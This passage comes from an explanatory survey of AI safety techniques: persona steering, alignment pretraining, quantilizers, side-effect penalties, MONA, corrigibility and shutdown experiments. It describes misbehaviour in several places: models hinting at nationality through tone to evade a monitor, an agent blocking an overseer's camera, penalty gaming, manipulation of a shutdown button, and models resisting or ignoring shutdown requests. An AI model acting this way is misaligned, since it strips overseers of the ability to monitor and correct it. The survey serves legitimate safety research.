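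*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour repeatedly. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can also shift substantially when different judges score the same answers. It seems well established that narrow training can have broad effects, but any particular percentage deserves less trust.

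Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona that the model has already learned from human writing. Others emphasise the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself. A steering method that acts on a persona may do nothing if the cause is something else.

### Adding a trait to prevent it

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a way to change a model's persona by changing its activations. To find the vector for a trait such as malice, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be malicious and under instructions not to be, then subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations makes its answers more malicious.

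To prevent malice, the researchers add a vector that produces it while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. Training changes a model only as far as needed to fit the examples. If the vector already supplies the malice in them, there is less need for training to build it into the model. The researchers then remove the vector, and the model stays closer to its original character. This worked on two small open models for malice, flattery and making things up, with little loss of general ability.

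Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, count this kind of steering among the best defences against emergent misalignment. They also mention a similar method, inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so the model learns to misbehave when asked rather than as a general habit. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, unrelated to emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

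To use persona vectors, developers must also name the trait and produce examples of it. They can do this for malice, but would struggle with a superintelligence's subtly wrong concept of human welfare.

### Stories about AI in the training text

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to start a machine's moral education early. For a language model, the earliest stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Some of that text is about AI, and it often describes AI behaving badly. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model received ordinary text, and another received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the training consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems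 in dangerous situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

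| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 45 or 51 per cent doesn't suggest a strong preference for bad behaviour. The drop to 9 per cent is much more impressive, especially since it was similar on the second set of questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that their documents often show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contained hardly any such choices.

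Adding the good examples in just the last 1 per cent of this initial training produced most of the benefit, and average scores on tests of ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### Whether the changes would last

The benefit persisted after ordinary further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and behave safely. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the good examples then chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data, all four developed emergent misalignment.

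A superintelligence might also change itself. Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to protect their goals implies that early shaping could last a very long time, whether people got it right or slightly wrong. Goertzel is less sure, and in the 2012 dialogue he suggested that real minds run partly on processes outside their explicit goals, so they may drift away from stupid goals, such as turning all matter into images of Mickey Mouse. But a mind could drift away from a friendly goal too, and Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument that minds drift mostly in good directions. The proofs about self-modification don't settle which way a system would change.

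Another worry is that a superintelligence would meet choices that nobody had written about. The scenarios in the second set were new to Tice's models, but they were still short written questions with two possible answers. Current fixes can also fail outside the conditions in which developers test them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. After each method was used, certain prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered the bad behaviour, though less often than without it.

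These experiments also all measure models' answers, not their aims. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their small models can't do the more sophisticated things people fear, such as pretending to have the desired aims during training in order to keep different ones. A better score is some evidence of a better disposition in a model that can't pretend, but a superintelligence could score perfectly whatever its aims were. The experiments therefore show that people can change the behaviour of present systems a lot, but not how much the same methods would raise g.

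### When a lever has side effects

Training that has surprising side effects still counts as steering if, overall, it makes a feared outcome less likely. It doesn't necessarily count as control, since someone who fine-tunes a model to write insecure code and gets one that praises tyranny has clearly not controlled it.

A fall in overall misbehaviour can hide a rise in rare kinds of conversation. Suppose a fix reduces misbehaviour from 10 to 4 per cent in ordinary conversations but raises it from 10 to 50 per cent in one unusual kind that makes up a thousandth of all conversations. Overall misbehaviour falls to about 4 per cent, but if a catastrophe can happen only in the unusual kind, the fix has made it five times more likely. In Dubiński's results, misbehaviour fell even where triggers remained, but an average over ordinary conversations wouldn't have distinguished those results from the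 hypothetical ones.

An intervention's effect can even reverse between stages of training. In Tice's experiment, training on documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices on the first set of questions from 45 to 51 per cent. After later safety training, however, that model made misaligned choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Developers who tested the models at only one stage would have missed this reversal.

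Some side effects of training may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers can also check a model repeatedly during training and return to an earlier version if a problem appears, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends. Both methods make it safer to train a model without fully understanding how the training will change it. But developers can return to an earlier version only while they still control the training, and they will know to do so only if their tests detect the side effect.

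## Limiting how far the system optimises

Training may leave a system with aims that are slightly wrong in ways no test has revealed, but designers can still limit how hard the system pursues them. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while an unlimited one might fill galaxies with pink cars to raise its score slightly. A limit on extreme plans would cover even those nobody has thought of, but it is difficult to decide what counts as extreme.

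### Picking from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed judging plans by how unusual they are. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy, a trusted pattern of behaviour such as what a person would probably do. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a system has to make money on the stock market, and its base policy is equally likely to make any of 10,000 trades that a human trader might make. With q = 0.01, the system picks at random from the 100 trades with the highest expected profit. A maximiser would always make the most profitable trade, even if it worked by crashing the market, whereas the quantilizer would make that trade only one time in a hundred.

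Taylor's guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction. The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

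Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, even if designers don't know which actions are harmful or why. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, reports that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value.

If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time it chooses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 per cent. But the total risk grows as the system makes more choices.

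| Number of choices | Chance of disaster, base policy | Chance of disaster, quantilizer at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

A system that makes one choice a minute reaches 10,000 in a week.

Quantilizing each choice separately gives less protection against disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each of them one time in a hundred, so it takes all three one time in a million. If each of these actions makes up the top 1 per cent at its step, a system that quantilizes each choice separately takes all three every time. Quantilizing the whole three-step plan would limit the chance to one in ten thousand, but the system would then have to rank complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for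 decisions with many steps, but it assumes that the costs of different steps are independent, so it doesn't cover disasters like this one.

The guarantee also covers only harms. Suppose 99 per cent of people's actions each do one unit of good, the other 1 per cent each do 99 units of harm, and the system's score ignores both. The good and the harm cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful actions and do 99 units of harm every time.

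In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was scored on how far it leaned, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, so Carey's summary that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too generous.

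### Where the base policy comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple picked is probably safe, even though nobody has checked each one. But somebody has to supply a set of actions that are mostly safe, and for tasks beyond human ability there may be no such set.

A quantilizer can raise the base policy's chance of success, like its expected harm, by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose one in a billion of the plans that a human researcher might write would cure a certain disease. For a quantilizer to find a cure half the time, q can be at most two in a billion. The limit on expected harm is then at least 500 million times the base policy's expected harm, which is too loose to be useful for a disaster that the base policy causes one time in a million. Designers could divide the research into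 steps that people can do, but this brings back the problem of repeated choices. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem.

Using a learned imitation of people as the base policy creates a further problem. Developers of language models commonly do something like this. After pretraining, they train a model further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

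KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the new system and the base policy give to action a. If the base policy would never take some action, a system that might take it has an infinite divergence. A bad action that the base policy hardly ever takes therefore remains rare as long as the permitted divergence is small.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this protection can fail when the base policy only imitates a trusted person. An imitator's predictions are uncertain in situations outside its training data, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. A system optimising for reward can exploit this. Suppose the imitator gives a one in ten thousand chance to a lethal action that no human would take. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take that action one time in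 a hundred.

Their proof concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue the reward by any means. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the twin takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator still gives it at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight. Once the event happens, a system can follow the twin's predictions indefinitely while adding only about Δ bits, in total, to its divergence from the imitator.

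More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the imitator sees more of the world, simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep meeting new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so an experiment with the open language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. An agent learned to play a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy, and the agent had a fixed total allowance for departing from that policy. With the larger of two allowances, the agent used enough of it early on to switch to saying nothing, after which staying silent used very little more. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and received half the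 maximum reward. With the smaller allowance, the agent did the same less consistently. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the trained agents' 85 to 89 per cent of the time.

The smaller allowance was enough to make the teacher's silence a certainty, though it occurs in only about one in 22,000 of the base model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. The experiment shows that a system can stay close to an imitator and still behave very differently from the people the imitator copies. But a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't show that a system would seize control of its rewards.

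Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 30, 20 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it 0. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. As long as the true explanation remains among the plausible ones, any system close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. The chance of asking also falls towards zero over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and somebody would have to be available to answer its requests. Cohen and colleagues expect the result to be only "decently-superhuman", since avoiding everything a human might never do also rules out some very good ideas.

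### Penalising side effects

A system's side effects can be limited without giving it a human example to follow. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of "low impact" that would stop even a superintelligence from changing the world extensively. One of their ideas is to compare how a few important features of the world would turn out if the system acted and if it did nothing.

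Penalising every change would forbid useful work. Taylor and colleagues (2016) give the example of a system building a house for a homeless family. It should change the family's life without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials. Designers can penalise demolition, but not side effects they haven't anticipated.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid listing side effects by measuring how an action changes what the system could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the system a set of auxiliary goals besides its main task. The system earns

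R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R(s, a) is the task's reward for action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how well the system could achieve auxiliary goal i from then on. The fraction is the average change in these abilities divided by their average size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, lowers one of these values to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, so with a penalty weight of λ = 0.67 the robot's reward falls by about 0.2. The robot will walk around the crate if the detour reduces its reward by less than that and doesn't change its ability to achieve either goal. The penalty is the same for an increase in ability as for a decrease, which discourages the robot from gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

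The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. They compared it with an ordinary learner and with several variants, including one that looked only one step ahead and one that compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | One-step AUP | AUP compared with never acting | Full AUP |
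|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | fails | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| Bumping into a person | fails | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| Disabling an off-switch | fails | fails | avoids | avoids |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids |

A system can game a penalty. In one example, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. One variant collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it was penalised for differences from the world in which it had never acted, where the vase broke. Full AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

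The one-step version failed for a different reason. If the agent can disable the switch now or a moment later, waiting changes its abilities very little, so disabling it now carries almost no penalty. In a simplified calculation with the tests' settings, the unscaled penalty is 1 instead of 250. Full AUP uses a perfect model of its world to predict consequences nine steps ahead. Nobody has such a model of the real world, and a harmful process could easily take longer than the period the system predicts.

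The random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues conclude that many goals depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine can't make any kind of part. But in a world much larger than a grid world, a system could destroy something that none of its auxiliary goals depends on.

The penalty's strength, λ, is also hard to set. With λ above 1, the agent in these worlds never reached its goal, because doing so would have left it unable to do anything else, and the penalty for that exceeded the reward. When λ was too low, the side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the system does useful work. For an ambitious task, though, the first penalty weak enough to allow the work may also allow a disaster.

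*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ as the system operates, which gives a mathematical limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful when people can observe mistakes and recover from them, but much less useful if the first mistake could be human extinction.

### Rewarding only steps that people understand

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to high rewards. It may discover a long strategy that scores well for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent training from rewarding such strategies. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training strengthens an action according to the sum of all later rewards. MONA uses only

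r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where the second term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. A step that secretly prepares a trick earns nothing extra when the trick pays off.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. Under MONA, the model earned no more for writing easy tests than for writing good ones, so training did not favour them. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate,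 high-quality tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost none of these hints. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

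In the third, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with very inaccurate approval, agents with some planning horizons did the task well without blocking the camera.

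MONA's protection depends on overseers approving actions they expect to help, without waiting to see the results. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen model finished each task and approval depended on the result. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. Overseers can still watch the results and stop a system that goes wrong, but if they use the results to decide which actions to approve, they may start rewarding tricks they don't understand.

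MONA also doesn't prevent one-step tricks. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised the tests and printed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for people to judge, but a superintelligence might do serious harm in one small step, such as sending a persuasive message. It would still have a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. It might also carry out a long deception because of aims it acquired in earlier training, since MONA removes only the incentive that its own stage of training would add.

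### What the limits cost

Limits that stop a system from finding dangerous plans can also stop it from finding brilliant ones. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought its "Move 37" was a blunder. Overseers who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Systems trained with MONA can still outperform humans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the trained system will do at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually detect and correct.

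Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about making a system optimise less strongly in general. It expects this to reduce performance too much, because the restriction weakens useful planning as well as harmful planning. It considers short-sighted training more promising. Any loss of performance gives a competing developer a reason to leave the limit out.

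How much is lost by restricting the system depends on how well the score reflects what people want. In Go, the score is exactly right, so any restriction that makes the system win less is a loss. In the programming experiment, the score was flawed, and the restricted model did better work despite scoring lower. A competitor who looked only at the training scores would think the restriction had made the model worse.

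## Keeping the system open to correction and shutdown

Designers may set a system's limits wrongly, or leave them out to keep up with a competitor. Neither mistake has to be final if people can still stop and repair the system. As with the thermostat, they don't need to foresee an error if they can notice and undo it in time.

A superintelligence might be able to prevent people from correcting it, so correction would depend partly on its cooperation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and must stay correctable as it changes and build only new systems that are corrigible.

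### Why rewarding shutdown goes wrong

Soares and colleagues argue, as Bostrom does, that an agent has a reason to stop people from changing its goals. They add that this holds even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it different goals.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks such arguments need stronger assumptions. A system may have many aims, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, resisting their request to stop goes against that aim. A catastrophe would also set back many other aims. This is a fair logical point, but corrigibility matters most when training has failed to make the system respect people's wishes.

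Programmers could penalise deception and tampering. Soares and colleagues reject this because the system would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

Rewarding the system for shutting down when people press a button creates a different problem, because the system may still gain by influencing whether they press it. Suppose the system's normal work is worth 10 to it, and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the button. By giving up work worth 1, the system could either talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 per cent. The table shows the expected value of each choice to the system.

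| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Talk them out of it | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The system avoids manipulating people only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation takes a tenth as much effort, the range shrinks to roughly 9.8 to 10.0, and a superintelligence would probably find manipulation easy. The right reward also changes whenever the system's prospects change.

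Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the system always expects as much from being shut down as from continuing. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system has no incentive to make people more or less likely to press the shutdown button, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software for construction machines, for example, it will make no effort to ensure that they obey a shutdown signal.

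The system also gains a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The system could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so carrying on would be worth 10, and the adjustment would make shutdown worth 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, because its prospects are then worth 10 either way, rather than 5. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

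*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system worked out how to escape people's control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, which would also warn people how capable it had become. The system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this danger is not so serious. That seems most plausible when the system has access to its own shutdown button.

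### The off-switch game

A machine has more reason to keep its off-switch if it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an act worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the act's value, they will allow it when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Letting the human decide is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot leaves its off switch working because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

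This advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, the robot does better by acting without permission, and this threshold is lower for a more confident robot.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
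|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. A superintelligence might see adults the same way, and it might be confident but wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, so it experiments to find out. But it is certain of the goal, so it would resist people who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

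Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what people want. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

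### Whether nearly corrigible is close enough

Paul Christiano has argued that a system doesn't need to be perfectly corrigible at first, because a roughly corrigible one would help people improve it. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he points out that agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would probably persist. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it has misunderstood them. For example, an assistant who writes long reports because she wrongly believes her boss likes them will write shorter ones once he corrects her, while one who loves long reports herself may not.

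Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start anywhere near the right point tend to move towards it. If he is right, developers have a much wider range of acceptable starting points.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that developers can fix only the faults they find. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake. They will soon stop the leaks, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and to prepare it for that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. In this analogy, the ship in the storm is an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

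A system might behave well in tests because of habits it would abandon after examining them. It might seek the approval of an imagined overseer whom it later learns to fool. It couldn't warn people about a fault it hadn't yet discovered. Training against each visible problem can also teach a system to pass the tests while leaving the cause in place.

According to the essay, every problem people fix improves their chances, but the gains will level off quickly and failure is almost certain. That estimate comes from imagining faults that tests would miss, a method the essay acknowledges could exaggerate the risk. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on the basin alone, but it doesn't rule out that a nearly corrigible system is safer than one that resists correction from the start.

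### Three recent proposals

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a "third line of defence" for cases where developers have failed to give a system good aims or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He would train the system to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, where a life ends when people shut the system down. It might prefer a ten-day life in which it makes more paperclips to one in which it makes fewer, but it would choose at random between any ten-day life and any twenty-day one.

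People can have similar preferences. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random if the mint came with chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent takes this further, because no improvement, however large, makes it prefer one length to another.

Suppose a system will score 10 if people shut it down early and 20 if they shut it down late, and the two are equally likely. It can raise the chance of late shutdown to 90 per cent by giving up one point in both cases. A system that maximises its expected score makes this trade, because its average rises from 15 to 18. Thornley's agent does not, because its score would fall from 10 to 9 if it were shut down early and from 20 to 19 if it were shut down late.

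To train this behaviour, developers reduce the reward when a system repeatedly chooses the same length, and they hide its earlier choices from it. The system then does best by choosing at random. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports tests on two small language models, using written choices much like this example. Training cut the average probability of choosing to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent in one model and from 42 to 23 per cent in the other.

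The proposal assumes that such training would carry over to far more capable systems, which nobody has shown. It also protects people only when the system would have to sacrifice something to resist shutdown. In a further test, delaying shutdown improved the score for every length of time the system might run, and one of the trained models still favoured the delay. If a system could do its work better by using parts from its off-switch, Thornley's condition wouldn't stop it. The condition doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid building others that resist shutdown either, though the system wouldn't sacrifice anything to keep this secret. Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much, because they won't accept a loss to keep working even when they could do far more good. But an agent that accepted losses to stay on whenever it expected to do more good would also do so when it was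 mistaken about what was good.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving a system five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that an ideal system of this kind always waits for approval in a one-step version of the off-switch game, even if the human often makes mistakes. If the system has learned the scores imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to the error.

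Nayebi's theorem for longer runs is much weaker than it looks. The safety margins have to exceed anything the system could gain later, and his conditions allow this only if the system values each step less than a ninth as much as the one before. The upper limit on the system's chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with every step. After ten steps it is over 400 million times the one-step limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the one-step limit is below one in 400 million.

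He also proves that a corrigible system can still do harm. To show that his design benefits people, he assumes a human who stops the system whenever the evidence suggests that acting would be worse than shutdown. If attackers can rewrite the system, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, though people can efficiently check a limited number of steps. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) had earlier added a safety layer to arbitrarily advanced agents, but its proof is similarly limited. It covers only "non-hostile universes", since strong enough hostile forces could break the layer.

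Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility a system's only goal. A system whose goals are to cure cancer and to be corrigible has a reason to resist shutdown until it finds the cure, whereas one whose only goal is corrigibility doesn't. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests several ways to train this, including human feedback aimed at deference, adversarial tests meant to provoke resistance, and a mathematical measure of corrigibility used as the reward. Harms later found that a measure he had proposed would have encouraged a system to take over the world and ruin it.

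Harms's approach assumes that developers can instil this one goal accurately enough for later corrections to work, and that those in charge will use their power well. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could redirect a correctable system from broadly beneficial goals to private ones, so it matters a great deal who may correct it. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Harms called his own agenda "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser.

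### What current models do

Current models usually stop when people ask them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest failure rate for any one model on one type of work was 11.7 per cent. Some models confirmed a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often giving the unfinished task as the reason.

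When the models had no way to check requests, the worst rate rose to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. The model that had most often ignored genuine requests obeyed none of the 32 fakes, while another obeyed 26. A system that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so people need a reliable way to prove who is giving the order.

Unclear instructions also explain some apparent resistance. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a shutdown would have interrupted the models' task. Three of the most capable models avoided it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they explained to the models exactly how to shut down.

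Thorstad points out that resisting shutdown during a harmless maths exercise is weak evidence that a system would resist when its actions threatened a catastrophe. But stopping in a harmless test is also weak evidence that it would stop when it had much more to lose.

### Noticing the error in time

People can't correct errors they don't notice, even if the system is perfectly corrigible. Suppose they notice 60 per cent of dangerous errors while they can still undo them, and the system accepts 99 per cent of their corrections. They then fix about 59 per cent of the errors. If the system accepted every correction, this would rise only to 60 per cent, whereas if people noticed 90 per cent of the errors in time and the system still accepted 99 per cent of corrections, they would fix about 89 per cent.

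People may struggle to judge work beyond their own abilities, and a system that openly accepts shutdown can still make a mistake that neither it nor they recognise. Some mistakes are also noticed too late to undo. If a system has already released an engineered virus, the epidemic will continue even if the system shuts down as soon as people ask.

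## Checking results and setting AI systems against each other

People who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning may still be able to check what it produces, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Among three billion users there are more than 10^2,000 possible groups of that size, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. But given a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check it.

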